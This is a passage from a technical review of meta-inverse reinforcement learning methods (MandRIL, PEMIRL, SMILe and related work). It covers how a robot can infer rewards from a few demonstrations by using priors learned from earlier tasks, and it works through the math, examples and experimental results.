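The box-carrying robot could keep a probability for each candidate reward because there were only two. A robot that sees a room through a camera has too many candidates for that. MandRIL, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses a neural network that turns an image into a reward for every square of the floor. In one of their experiments, the network had roughly 680,000 adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and every setting of the parameters gives a reward function. MandRIL can't keep a probability for every setting, so it stores a single setting, called the *starting point*.

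### Matching the demonstrated visits

Given some rewards, MandRIL solves a planning problem to find out how someone with those rewards would move under the maximum-entropy model, and how often they would visit each square on average. It then compares these expected visits with the demonstrated ones. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the demonstrations' probability, so rewards that explain the demonstrations better have a lower loss. The gradient of the loss, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

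∇L(θ) = (∂r/∂θ) (E[μ] − μ_D)

Here θ stands for the parameters, E[μ] for the expected visits to each square, and μ_D for the average visits in the demonstrations. The factor ∂r/∂θ measures how much each parameter affects each square's reward.

Suppose the coffee robot starts with equal returns for the straight path and the path round the rug, so each has a probability of 50%, and the person goes round. A square that only the straight path crosses has 0.5 expected visits and no demonstrated ones. Expected minus demonstrated visits is +0.5, so a step down the gradient lowers that square's reward. For a square that only the path round crosses, the difference is −0.5 and the reward goes up. The changes stop when the expected visits equal the demonstrated ones. With a single demonstration this never happens, because the path round would need a probability of 100%, which requires an infinite difference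 in return. An algorithm that keeps running on one demonstration will therefore keep exaggerating whatever distinguishes the demonstrated path.

The network computes all the rewards from the same parameters, so an update can't change the reward of one square alone. If the squares beside the wall look darker, an update may raise the reward of dark squares in this room and every other room. This is useful if the person likes walking by the wall, but harmful if the shade was a coincidence.

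### Training for what happens after the update

To choose the starting point, Xu and colleagues adapted a general algorithm, MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, developed for image classification, curve fitting and reinforcement learning. MAML looks for parameters from which one or a few gradient steps, on a little data from a new task, give good results on other data from the same task. MandRIL does this with the maximum-entropy loss, repeating these steps during meta-training:

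1. Draw a batch of earlier tasks.
2. For each task, take a few demonstrations and compute the gradient of their loss, L_tr, at the current starting point θ.
3. Make the *inner update*, φ = θ − α∇L_tr(θ), where α is the step size. The result φ is the adapted reward function for that task.
4. Take different demonstrations of the same task and compute L_test(φ), the loss of the adapted reward function on them.
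5. Make the *outer update*, which moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers the sum of these held-out losses.

Only θ carries over to the next round. For a new task, the robot performs only the second and third steps, which it may repeat several times. Testing on held-out demonstrations discourages starting points from which the network memorises the path it was trained on.

A simpler approach would skip the inner update and minimize the average loss over the earlier tasks. This finds the best single reward function for those tasks, which can be a poor place to start learning. Take a case with one parameter, a step size of 0.1 and two equally common kinds of task, with losses θ² and 4(θ − 1)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 0.8, while MAML with one inner step would choose 0.2.

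| Starting point | Sum of the two losses before adapting | Sum after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 2.60 | 0.13 |

The second kind of task has a steeper loss, so one step covers 80% of the distance to its optimum, compared with 20% for the first kind. It is therefore better to start near the first kind's optimum, which is slower to reach. MAML's starting point is a bad reward function, but it becomes a good one after a step toward either optimum.

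### The gradient through the update

The outer update needs the gradient of L_test(φ) with respect to θ, although θ affects this loss only through φ. By the chain rule, this gradient is

(I − α∇²L_tr(θ)) × (∂r/∂φ) × (E[μ] − μ_test)

The last two factors are again the visit-matching gradient, but for the adapted reward and the held-out demonstrations. In the first factor, I is the identity matrix and ∇²L_tr is the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss. This factor accounts for how moving the starting point also changes the inner step.

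Suppose the only parameter is how much the return of the path round the rug exceeds that of the straight path. It starts at 0, α is 1, and the person goes round. The inner gradient is −0.5, so the parameter moves to 0.5 and the probability of going round rises to 62%. If the held-out demonstration also goes round, the gradient at the new value is 0.62 − 1 = −0.38. The outer gradient is smaller in magnitude because a slightly higher start would have made the inner step slightly smaller. The second derivative at the start is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the outer gradient is (1 − 0.25) × −0.38, or about −0.28.

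With many squares, the second derivative depends on how changing each square's reward affects the expected visits to every square. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues derive the exact answer, the covariance matrix of the visits. Its entry for two squares is positive if the same paths tend to cross both, and negative if paths tend to cross one or the other. However, their formula for the outer gradient keeps only the diagonal of this matrix, which holds the effect of each square's reward on visits to that same square.

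Two competing paths show what this leaves out. Let square A lie only on the straight path and square B only on the path round, with each path having a probability of one half. The two matrices are:

| | Exact: effect on visits to A | Exact: effect on visits to B | Diagonal only: effect on A | Diagonal only: effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising A's reward | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Raising B's reward | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

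If A becomes more attractive, people who switch to A stop crossing B. The diagonal version leaves this out, so it predicts that people take more than one path on average. If both rewards rise by the same amount, people's choices don't change, but the diagonal version predicts more visits to both.

The error carries over to the parameters. If one parameter raises A's reward and lowers B's equally, the exact second derivative is 1 and the diagonal gives 0.5. It gets worse on longer routes. When the path round has four squares of its own and a single parameter sets the reward of all four, the exact value is 16 × 0.25 = 4, while the diagonal gives 4 × 0.25 = 1. (A neural network adds another term to the second derivative, because its rewards don't change in proportion to its parameters. The simplification doesn't affect that term.)

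This simplification probably does little harm. The inner update doesn't use the covariance matrix, so the robot still interprets a new demonstration correctly, and the simplification worsens only the search for the starting point. Finn and colleagues tried MAML without any second derivatives and got almost the same accuracy on an image benchmark. The simplification may exist only in the written formula, since the pseudocode for MandRIL just calls for the chain rule, which software can apply exactly.

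### Why a few steps act like a prior

Gradient descent has no term for prior probability, so it isn't obvious that a starting point deserves the name "prior". Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, explain the connection. Suppose the loss on the new data is quadratic, with its minimum at φ* and a second derivative, or curvature, of h. Each step shrinks the distance to φ* by a factor of 1 − αh. After k steps from θ, the parameter is therefore a weighted average of the starting point and the value that fits the data best:

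φ_k = (1 − αh)^k θ + [1 − (1 − αh)^k] φ*

A MAP estimate with a normally distributed prior centred on θ is also a weighted average of the two. They coincide exactly if the prior's variance is

Q = ((1 − αh)^(−k) − 1) / h

With a curvature of 2 and a step size of 0.1, the weights are:

| Steps | Weight of the data | Weight of the starting point | Variance of the matching prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
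| 3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 42.9 |

So the learner relies less on the prior as it takes more inner steps, and after enough of them it effectively ignores the prior. In experiments with images of game characters, Xu and colleagues used one or three inner steps in training but allowed up to 20 on new tasks. If the table's numbers applied there, the starting point would have kept at least half of the weight in training but could have kept as little as 1% on new tasks.

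The weights also differ between directions in parameter space. Where the demonstrations are uninformative, the loss is nearly flat and the parameters hardly move. With a curvature of 0.02 instead of 2, even 20 steps give the data a weight of only 4%. In the coffee example, shifting reward between avoiding the rug and walking by the wall doesn't change the loss, so the split between them depends only on the starting point.

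The analogy is imperfect, though. A Bayesian robot gives ten demonstrations more weight than one. With the prior variance of 0.125 from the first row, one demonstration has a weight of 0.20, and ten equally informative ones would have a weight of 0.71. MandRIL averages the visits over the demonstrations rather than adding them up, so in the quadratic case a single step gives the data a weight of 0.20 whether there is one demonstration or ten. Someone has to allow more steps when there is more evidence. Unlike a hierarchical model, the outer update also doesn't directly learn how much tasks vary. Xu and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of steps by trying a few values.

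The exact match also holds only for quadratic losses, and the maximum-entropy loss isn't quadratic even with one parameter. Xu and colleagues accept that for a deep network the Gaussian reading is a coarse approximation and that the adapted parameters are unlikely to be the peak of a posterior. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give a reassuring result for ordinary linear regression. They compare early stopping with ridge regression, which is the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior with equal variance in every direction. If the stopping time matches the strength of that prior and the steps are infinitely small, the expected squared error from stopping early is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. Their proof doesn't cover neural networks.

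MandRIL still ends with a point estimate, however many steps it takes, so a planner can't use the result to work out whether asking would be worthwhile. Grant and colleagues extended MAML to place a normal distribution around the adapted parameters, narrower in directions where the data is more informative. When they fitted it to points from a sine wave, the curves it sampled varied more if the points were less informative. On a standard image test, in which a network must recognise five new classes from one example each, accuracy was 49.4% with the extension and 48.7% without it, each with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Training took nine hours with the extension instead of five. A normal distribution has only one peak, so the extension wouldn't represent uncertainty between two quite different rewards. Grant and colleagues suggest a mixture of several normal distributions for such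 cases.

### Learning rewards from images in SpriteWorld

Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL in SpriteWorld, a simulated world with graphics from the computer game *StarCraft*. Each task has three *sprites*, small pictures of buildings or characters, on randomly generated ground. One sprite is the goal and the other two are obstacles. The agent moves on a 20 × 20 grid and can step to any of the eight neighbouring squares. The true reward subtracts 8 points for an obstacle, 2 for a square of grass and 1 for a square of dirt. The reward network receives only an 80 × 80 pixel image and has to learn what all of these look like.

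Xu and colleagues learned the prior from 1,000 training tasks, using 100 different sprites. In each of the 32 test tasks, the agent adapted its reward function to one or more demonstrations in one arrangement of the sprites, then had to use it after the same sprites had moved. A network that had only memorised the demonstrated path would do well in the first arrangement but badly in the second. They measured how much return, under the true reward, the agent lost by planning with the inferred reward.

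The experiments compared MandRIL with three other ways of using the same earlier tasks. One network took a map of the demonstrated visits as an extra input. Another, a recurrent network, read the demonstration one position at a time. Neither computed an IRL gradient on the new task, so both had to learn from examples how a demonstration should change the rewards. The third approach trained a network on the average gradient over all the tasks, then continued training it on the new one. The experiments also included a network trained on each new task from random parameters.

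All of these methods could fit the sprite arrangement used in the demonstrations. After the sprites moved, MandRIL did about as well as before, while the others overfitted until they had at least ten demonstrations. Learning from scratch was the strongest competitor, and it matched MandRIL once both had 20 or more. The learned starting point therefore reduced the number of demonstrations needed but gave no lasting advantage, as one would expect of a prior that more evidence can outweigh.

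The comparison with average-gradient training is more informative about MandRIL itself, because both approaches use the same tasks and network. Training on the average gradient of all the tasks gave worse results than random parameters, and training on just one earlier task gave about the same results as random parameters. MandRIL's advantage evidently came from choosing the starting point for how well it adapts, not just from having seen other tasks. The poor result from average-gradient training isn't very surprising in SpriteWorld, where a sprite that is the goal in one task can be an obstacle in another. A reward function that suits the average task has to treat that sprite as something between the two.

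MandRIL also kept its lead when tested on sprites not seen in training. This is good evidence that the network learned how to attach a reward to a new object, not only which familiar objects to prefer. However, the test was narrow because it used only five new sprites, which can form ten different sets of three, and the same kinds of ground as in training.

### Fetching and navigating in simulated houses

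The second experiment used rooms from SUNCG, a collection of three-dimensional models of houses. At each position and orientation on a grid, the network received a panoramic first-person view instead of a map from above. The view consisted of four small images with labels marking the kinds of object in sight. In NAV tasks the agent had to go to a particular place or object, and in PICK tasks it had to pick up an object and take it somewhere else. There were 1,004 training tasks, 236 test tasks, and another 173 tasks in houses that the agent had never seen. The agent received five demonstrations of each new task.

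Xu and colleagues took the set-up from earlier work in which the agent always started in the same place, so it could succeed by repeating the demonstrated path. To prevent this, they moved the agent 30 random steps before each attempt.

MandRIL succeeded more often than the same kind of network learning each task from scratch. Average-gradient training again left the agent worse off than starting with random parameters. Xu and colleagues also tuned a momentum term, which often speeds up learning, for the scratch and pretrained versions. MandRIL's inner updates used plain gradient descent, so the comparison was not biased against learning from scratch.

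The overall success rates need correcting before anyone relies on them. An overall rate should be the average of the PICK and NAV rates, weighted by the number of tasks of each kind. All the methods faced the same tasks, so the weights should be the same for all of them. In the main comparison, the other methods' results imply that PICK made up about half of the ordinary test tasks and just under a third of those in unseen houses. Using these weights for MandRIL gives lower totals than the published ones:

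| MandRIL's success rate | PICK | NAV | Published total | Total implied by the other methods' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | 52.3% | 90.7% | 77.3% | About 72% |
| Unseen houses | 56.3% | 91.0% | 82.6% | About 80% |

MandRIL's PICK and NAV scores would combine to 77.3% only if PICK made up just 35% of the tasks. The cause could be an error in calculating the totals or copying the separate scores. The ranking stays the same, but the totals overstate MandRIL's lead over the other methods, so the separate PICK and NAV scores are the better basis for comparison. By those scores, the agent failed almost half of the fetching tasks, even though it had a thousand earlier tasks and five demonstrations to learn from.

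To test whether the agent needed a reward function at all, Xu and colleagues tried DAgger, an imitation method in which an expert also says what to do in states the learner reaches by itself. With as many samples as there were demonstrations, DAgger succeeded in 1.0% of PICK and 12.8% of NAV test tasks. Inferring a reward from the demonstrations and then planning with it worked far better here than copying actions, even without a prior.

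### When earlier tasks do harm

Researchers use the term *negative transfer* when learning from earlier tasks makes performance on a new one worse. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned this informal idea into a definition, which compares an algorithm with itself:

negative transfer gap = error with the earlier tasks − error without them

A positive gap means that the earlier tasks did harm. Average-gradient training caused this negative transfer in both SpriteWorld and the SUNCG houses, where the same network did better when it started from random parameters. A comparison with a weaker method that also used the earlier tasks would not have shown this.

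*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) lists four factors that can contribute to negative transfer: differences between the old and new tasks, the transfer algorithm, poor data from the old tasks, and poor data from the new one. Zhang and colleagues regard the first as the root of the problem. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, however, MandRIL improved on learning from scratch with the same earlier tasks that made average-gradient training fail, so the algorithm must be mostly responsible for that failure. Of the roughly fifty methods in the survey, only six are designed to rule out negative transfer. The size of the negative transfer can't always be calculated either, since this requires labelled data from the new task, which a robot in someone's home wouldn't have.

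The same earlier data can help on one task and hurt on another. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) compared a network that only copied demonstrations of the new task with one that had first trained on demonstrations of related tasks. The earlier training raised the success rate from 30.5% to 57.2% for opening a drawer and from 38.0% to 69.0% for pressing a button behind a wall. But it lowered the rate from 53.6% to 15.4% in a maze and from 22.0% to 0.4% for stacking blocks. The second network also took a demonstration as an extra input, so this isn't quite the comparison Wang and colleagues define.

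Too strong a prior can be a problem even when the tasks are closely related. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the Gaussian prior out explicitly instead of leaving it to early stopping. They added a penalty to the loss for each task i:

½ λ ‖θ_i − θ̄‖²

Here θ_i contains the rewards in task i, and θ̄ is the average of θ_i over all tasks. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ. Unlike MandRIL, this method explicitly sets how far a task's rewards may depart from those of the other tasks.

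The experiments used a 9 × 9 grid with dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One simulated person liked silver, another liked gold, and a third liked both, but all three had the same preferences about the ground. The algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations from two of them and between 1 and 100 from the remaining one. With λ at 0.1, it found a nearly optimal policy after two demonstrations from the remaining person in all five runs. Ordinary IRL needed at least 50 even in its best run. A version that pooled all the demonstrations did well for the person who liked both metals and badly for the other two, whose tastes conflicted.

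Setting λ to 0.01 made the results erratic when there were few demonstrations, as one would expect from a weak prior. Setting it to 1 also made them erratic, and Gleave and Habryka suspect that such a strong prior leaves the algorithm too sensitive to the particular demonstrations it saw in the other tasks. All three settings did nearly as well as possible after about 20 demonstrations. The choice of λ therefore matters most when demonstrations are scarce, though there is also the least evidence to guide it then. The algorithm learned a separate reward for each square, so unlike MandRIL's network, it couldn't have applied what it learned to a rearranged grid.

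### Known dynamics and simulated demonstrators

MandRIL requires the *dynamics* of every environment, meaning the probability of each outcome of each action, to calculate the expected visits. It also has to plan again after every change to the rewards. With a batch of 16 tasks and three inner steps, as in some versions of the SpriteWorld experiment, a single outer update involves 64 planning problems. This is manageable on a grid of 400 squares, but not for a robot arm with continuous states, where nobody can predict exactly what will happen when it pushes a pile of dishes.

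Gleave and Habryka tried to remove this limitation by combining a learned starting point with *adversarial IRL*, which trains a reward network to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour while the agent learns to earn that reward. The agent can find out what its actions do by trying them. They moved the starting point part of the way towards the parameters learned for each task, instead of differentiating through the inner updates.

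Gleave and Habryka tested the method on a simulated car in a valley with a flag on the hill at each end. Reaching the right flag earned 100 points and reaching the wrong one lost 100. When the right flag was always on the same side, the method worked, but so did ordinary adversarial IRL with very few demonstrations, so a prior could add little. When the sides changed at random between attempts and the agent had to go by the flag's colour, ordinary adversarial IRL did not reliably find a good solution even with 100 demonstrations. The version with a learned starting point failed too, because it can improve only if learning within each task makes progress. Gleave and Habryka attribute these failures to adversarial IRL's difficulty with experts whose best behaviour takes two very different forms. Even where the car learned to drive well, a new policy trained on the inferred reward usually failed,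 so the reward network may not have captured the goal on its own.

Access to the earlier environments is a further obstacle. Liu and Zhang point out that a company might have recordings of robots cleaning many differently furnished rooms, but would find it hard to recreate those rooms for meta-training. Their method needs only the recordings from earlier tasks and practice in the new one. One network learns from all the recordings to predict whether an action fits a given demonstration, and another estimates how many steps the robot is from a state like those in the demonstrations. The method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average across nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks.

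A meta-IRL method in the same comparison scored only 11.0%, which Liu and Zhang attribute to how much of the fixed budget meta-training uses. That method infers a latent task variable rather than adapting a starting point, so its score doesn't measure MandRIL's performance. The comparison also covered only one target task at a time, and meta-training is easier to justify when many new tasks will follow. Still, the result suggests that success on a small grid with known dynamics may not carry over to robotics.

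The demonstrators in SpriteWorld were programs that followed the true reward, so the experiment can't show how much a few gradient steps would magnify the quirks of real people. For meta-training, Xu and colleagues could also calculate the expert's expected visits from the true reward instead of relying on a few sample paths, which are all a robot would have if it learned its starting point from real homes.

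The simulated demonstrators also shared most of their preferences: in every SpriteWorld task, they preferred dirt to grass and wanted to avoid obstacles. Only the choice of goal and obstacles changed between tasks, and the new sprites differed only in appearance. No demonstrator in the 32 test tasks preferred grass, so the experiment couldn't show how many demonstrations MandRIL would need to unlearn a preference shared by all 1,000 earlier tasks.

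## Simulation experiments on inferring which task is being shown

MandRIL adjusts a network's parameters for every new task. Another family of methods keeps the parameters fixed after meta-training. Its reward function takes the state, the action and a *latent task variable*, m, and only m changes from task to task. This variable is a short list of numbers that represents the task, such as where someone wants a box put down. It is called latent because nobody observes it directly. To find the reward for a new task, the robot only has to infer m from a demonstration.

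Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, proposed a method of this kind called PEMIRL. It trains three networks together:

- an inference network q(m | τ), which turns a demonstration τ into a probability distribution over m
- a reward function f(s, a, m)
- a policy π(a | s, m), which tries to collect that reward

The robot learns from demonstrations of different tasks that are not labelled by task. MandRIL needs demonstrations sorted by task and known dynamics. PEMIRL needs neither, but the robot must be able to practise in the environment. Yu and colleagues also assume that only the reward depends on m. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a more general version in which the dynamics and the starting state can also depend on m.

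### Learning the reward with a classifier

The maximum-entropy model compares each path with all other possible paths, which is impossible to compute exactly for a robot arm with continuous states. PEMIRL therefore uses adversarial IRL. A classifier, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability that an action came from a demonstration and not from the robot's own policy:

D(s, a, m) = exp(f(s, a, m)) / (exp(f(s, a, m)) + π(a | s, m))

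The discriminator can improve only by changing f, so learning to classify actions means learning a reward. The policy learns to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π.

Suppose exp(f) is 0.6 for stepping around a rug, and the policy does this with probability 0.2. D is then 0.75, and the policy's reward for the step is log 3, or about 1.1. This reward shrinks as the policy takes the step more often, and reaches zero when the probability is 0.6. At that point D is 0.5, so the discriminator can no longer distinguish the robot from the person.

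Yu and colleagues prove that, if the outcome of every action is certain, the best policy for this objective produces paths with exactly the maximum-entropy probabilities. The robot can therefore use its policy's paths as samples instead of adding up all possible paths. They also use a separate network for reward terms of the form γh(next state) − h(current state). These terms cancel along a path, like the arbitrary numbers on the coffee robot's floor, and the separate network keeps them out of the rest of the reward, so the rest can describe the goal.

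### Why the reward might not depend on the task

Giving the reward function an extra input, m, doesn't ensure that m has any effect. Suppose that in half of all homes people go round the rug 90% of the time, and in the other half only 10% of the time. Across all homes, they go round it half the time. A reward function that gives both routes the same return matches this average without using m, but it is wrong in every home.

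PEMIRL therefore adds a term for the *mutual information* between m and the paths that the reward produces, which measures how much a path reveals about the task:

I(m; τ) = E[log p(m | τ) − log p(m)]

If the reward doesn't depend on m, a path gives no information about m, and the mutual information is zero bits (using base-2 logarithms). If the reward reproduces both kinds of home correctly, a path round the rug raises the probability of the first kind from 50% to 90%, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

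Since the true p(m | τ) is unknown, PEMIRL uses an inference network, q(m | τ), in its place. The robot picks a value of m, generates a path with the policy for that value, and passes the path to q. Training then raises the average of log q(m | τ), where m is the value that produced the path. This improves the network's estimates of m, and it also changes the reward function by raising the reward of paths from which q can easily infer the task.

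The logarithm penalises overconfidence. In the example, giving the likelier kind of home a probability of 90% scores −0.47 on average, while giving it 99% scores −0.68, because one answer in ten is then very wrong. However, the term could favour conspicuous behaviour over what people normally do. Yu and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.1, so matching the demonstrations counts for more.

### Sampling a prior that nobody supplied

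To practise, the robot needs values of m drawn from the prior over tasks, p(m), which it does not know. So it picks an earlier demonstration at random, passes it to the inference network and draws m from the distribution the network outputs.

This works because posteriors average to the prior. Suppose 80% of homes are of the first kind. People go round the rug in 74% of demonstrations, and each of these raises the probability of the first kind to 97%. Each of the other 26% lowers it to 31%. The average is 0.74 × 97% + 0.26 × 31%, which is 80%.

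The quality of the samples depends on the inference network, though. If it assigned every demonstration to the first kind of home, the robot would never practise for the second. Yu and colleagues' result holds when training has found the best settings for the networks, and they start q from a version already trained for imitation. The prior also reflects whichever tasks people recorded most often, which may not be the ones the robot will face.

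### Imitation from one demonstration

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in four simulated environments. A point had to reach a goal in a maze, a four-legged "ant" had to walk forwards or backwards, one robot arm had to sweep an object to a goal, and another had to push a mug. The ant environment had only those two tasks, while each of the others had 100 meta-training tasks and 30 meta-test tasks. The demonstrators were programs trained on the true reward, and the robot saw one demonstration of each test task.

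The comparison included two methods that also infer m but learn only a policy. Meta-IL copies actions, while Meta-InfoGAIL also uses a discriminator. The table gives the average return under the true reward, where higher is better.

| | Maze | Ant | Sweeping | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −5.2 | 969 | −50.9 | −23.4 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | 846 | −74.2 | −27.2 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.7 | 872 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
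| Meta-IL | −6.7 | 219 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
| Adversarial IRL without m | −18.2 | 128 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
| Random actions | −51.4 | −56 | −259.7 | −106.9 |

Without the latent variable, adversarial IRL learned an average of conflicting tasks and did badly everywhere. PEMIRL did modestly better than the other methods in sweeping, but in the other environments at least one method without a reusable reward did about as well. If the robot only has to repeat a task in a familiar environment, these results give little reason to learn a reward.

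### Changing the environment after the demonstration

In a harder test, Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration but kept the goal the same. They moved the maze's barrier to the other side, so the old route no longer worked, and they shortened and disabled the ant's two front legs. Some agents kept the policy they had learned, while others used a learned reward to train a new policy in the changed environment.

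| | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy from Meta-IL | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| Old policy from Meta-InfoGAIL | −29.4 | −51.1 |
| Old policy from PEMIRL | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy, reward from adversarial IRL without m | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy, reward from Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| New policy, reward from PEMIRL | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

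PEMIRL's old policy failed like the others, even though it came from the same training as the reward, because it still steered towards a gap that had closed. The reward described the goal well enough to train a new policy. Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator could not be used as a reward because its output was nearly the same everywhere by the end of training.

The maze result is more convincing than the ant result because the maze goals were new to the robot, while the ant had a new body but a familiar goal. The ant also earned less than half of the expert's return.

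Learning from one demonstration still required many training steps. Training the new policy took 5.4 million steps in the maze, compared with 4 million using the true reward, and 18 million with the ant, compared with 15 million. At ten steps a second, a physical robot would need about three weeks to take 18 million steps.

Yu and colleagues also repeated the moved-barrier maze test without the mutual-information term. The return fell from −14.1 to −39.2, which is worse than reusing an old policy. The complete method scored lower here than in the main experiment, so these figures are best compared only with each other. The number of values in m mattered much less. The task had three, but PEMIRL scored −10.6 with one and −15.4 with five. When the point's movements were slightly random, a case the proof doesn't cover, PEMIRL scored −17.4 and Meta-IL −30.6.

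### Acting on one draw from the posterior

The inference network gives a distribution over m, and therefore over reward functions. But to learn a new task, the robot draws a single value of m at random, then trains a policy and acts as if that value were certainly right.

In the coffee example with the rug against the wall, planning for the mean reward gave an expected return of −4, and planning for the wall reward, which was 55% likely, gave −5.6. A robot that draws one reward follows the wall 55% of the time and walks straight across otherwise, so its expected return is about −4.9, which is better than always planning for the more likely reward but worse than planning for the mean. Thompson sampling also draws at random, but it draws again as evidence arrives, whereas PEMIRL's robot doesn't revisit its choice after the demonstration.

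*SMILe* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) reaches the same −4.9 with a different method. It trains a policy to match what demonstrators would do in every task the demonstration might show, weighting each task by its probability. In the coffee example, a policy that did this perfectly would also follow the wall 55% of the time. SMILe turns demonstrations into a single code rather than a distribution over codes, so the robot can't check how uncertain it is before it acts.

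A distribution is useful for deciding when to ask a question only if it is *calibrated*. Among demonstrations that the inference network gives an 80% chance of showing a certain task, about 80% should show it. Yu and colleagues measured returns and did not report calibration. Calibration would be simple to check on the ant, which has only two tasks. An experimenter could show the network the first few steps of many walks and count how often its guess about the direction was right. The penalty for overconfidence gives some reason to expect good calibration on paths from the robot's own policy, but people may move differently.

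### Demonstrations under different dynamics

Ghasemipour and colleagues see less need to recover a reward. They think the main strength of maximum-entropy IRL is that it makes the robot visit the same states as the demonstrator. Copying actions does not ensure this, so a small mistake can take the robot to a state that no demonstration covers, where it makes a larger mistake.

One experiment tested SMILe on a simulated two-legged walker whose dynamics varied across 50 training settings and 25 new test settings. Each test setting came with one demonstration. On a scale where 0 is a policy trained only on the ordinary walker and 1 is an expert trained for the new setting, SMILe scored 0.71 and copying the demonstrated actions scored −0.40.

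In this experiment, the demonstrator was already using the changed body, so the demonstration showed how to move it. In PEMIRL's disabled-ant test, the demonstration came from a healthy ant, and the disabled ant had to find a new way of walking. If someone can give a fresh demonstration after every change, a policy may be enough. Otherwise the robot needs a reward that it can use to practise.

SMILe can also combine evidence from several demonstrations. In one test, the ant had to use one to eight demonstrations to learn a rule for sorting points, then walk to one of two places to give its answer. It was right 68% of the time, while copying actions did no better than chance. In a simpler test, in which a simulated cheetah had to run at a demonstrated speed, extra demonstrations of the new task helped very little.

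Gleave and Habryka, who combined adversarial IRL with a learned starting point, usually couldn't train a new policy on the rewards they inferred. PEMIRL's maze results are therefore encouraging, although the two methods faced different tests. A latent variable wouldn't necessarily have fixed Gleave and Habryka's other failure, in which a car had to choose between two flags. The correct direction changed between attempts at the same task, so a policy that knew the task would still have had to learn two very different routes. Gleave and Habryka keep a single reward function for each task. Their grid-world experiment also showed the limits of a prior, because every method failed when it had no demonstrations from the remaining person and that person liked only one of the metals.

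A change of dynamics can also mislead a robot that has confused preferences with dynamics. If every person who spared the rug had a dry floor, and every person who kept to the wall had a waxed one, a single latent variable could mix up the preference with the floor. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) uses one code for the dynamics and another for the goal. Training brings together the goal codes of states that share a goal under different dynamics, and the dynamics codes of states that share dynamics under different goals. The reward for a state is its similarity to demonstrations with the new task's dynamics plus its similarity to demonstrations with the new task's goal.

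ConTraIRL earned the highest return of the methods compared on four simulated benchmarks, which tested new combinations of familiar dynamics and goals. But the environment has to provide labels for the dynamics, the goal and the current stage of the task, and a few expert states from the new combination. Because the goal is labelled, the robot doesn't have to work out which goal a person has, and that is the hard part in someone's home. The method again produces a single reward function.

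### Rewards in large populations

Latent variables can also represent differences between people, such as the preferences of individual users or taxi drivers. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends PEMIRL to large populations whose members affect one another. Modelling every interaction would be far too slow, so the paper uses a *mean-field game*, in which each agent responds only to the overall distribution of agents across states. For example, a taxi driver's earnings depend on how many empty taxis are in each area, but not on who is driving them.

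The reward function is r(s, a, μ, m), where μ is the distribution of the population and m is the type of task. To estimate μ for one type, the method counts how often each state appears in the demonstrations, and weights each demonstration by the probability that it belongs to that type. (As printed, the formula adds up to the type's share of the demonstrations and not to 1, so the result still has to be divided by that share.)

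Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulations of virus infection, malware spread, and firms investing in product quality. The learned policies were close to the experts' policies, while two earlier mean-field methods without a latent variable did much worse. The evaluation compared policies and returns, but it didn't measure how often the method identified the right type or whether its probabilities were calibrated.

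They also applied the method to records of taxi rides in part of Queens, New York, with two possible values of m. Compared with an earlier pricing model, the new policy raised drivers' average profit by 2.3–3.4% and reduced the number of passengers by 0.4–0.7%. But they calculated these profits with a neural network that depends on m, and they only conjecture that m represents drivers' preferences. The gain is therefore a prediction, and testing it would require a trial with real drivers.

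### Training on known rewards

PEMIRL must infer the tasks from unlabelled demonstrations, whereas Schwarzer and colleagues train on tasks with known rewards. Their method also turns demonstrations into a code for the task, but it learns how behaviour relates to goals from the examples instead of assuming it.

This lets the method learn from demonstrators who make systematic mistakes. In some tests, the robot arm reached for the mirror image of the goal, and the inferred rewards still led to nearly optimal policies. Detecting such a mistake requires the known rewards as well as the behaviour, and demonstrators in new tasks must make the same mistake.

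The labels can be hard to collect. In the hardest tests, where the arm circled the wrong place, Schwarzer and colleagues varied the number of training tasks and the number of states with a known reward in each task. The table shows how much of the distance to the goal the resulting policies closed.

| Training data | Reaching | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 50% | 2% |
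| 80 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 81% | 50% |
| 1,280 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 86% | 61% |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 93% | 78% |
| True reward | 96% | 90% |

The third row uses less than a sixth as many labels as the second but gives better results on both tasks. More varied tasks evidently helped more than extra labels for the same tasks, as expected if the main difficulty is learning the prior.

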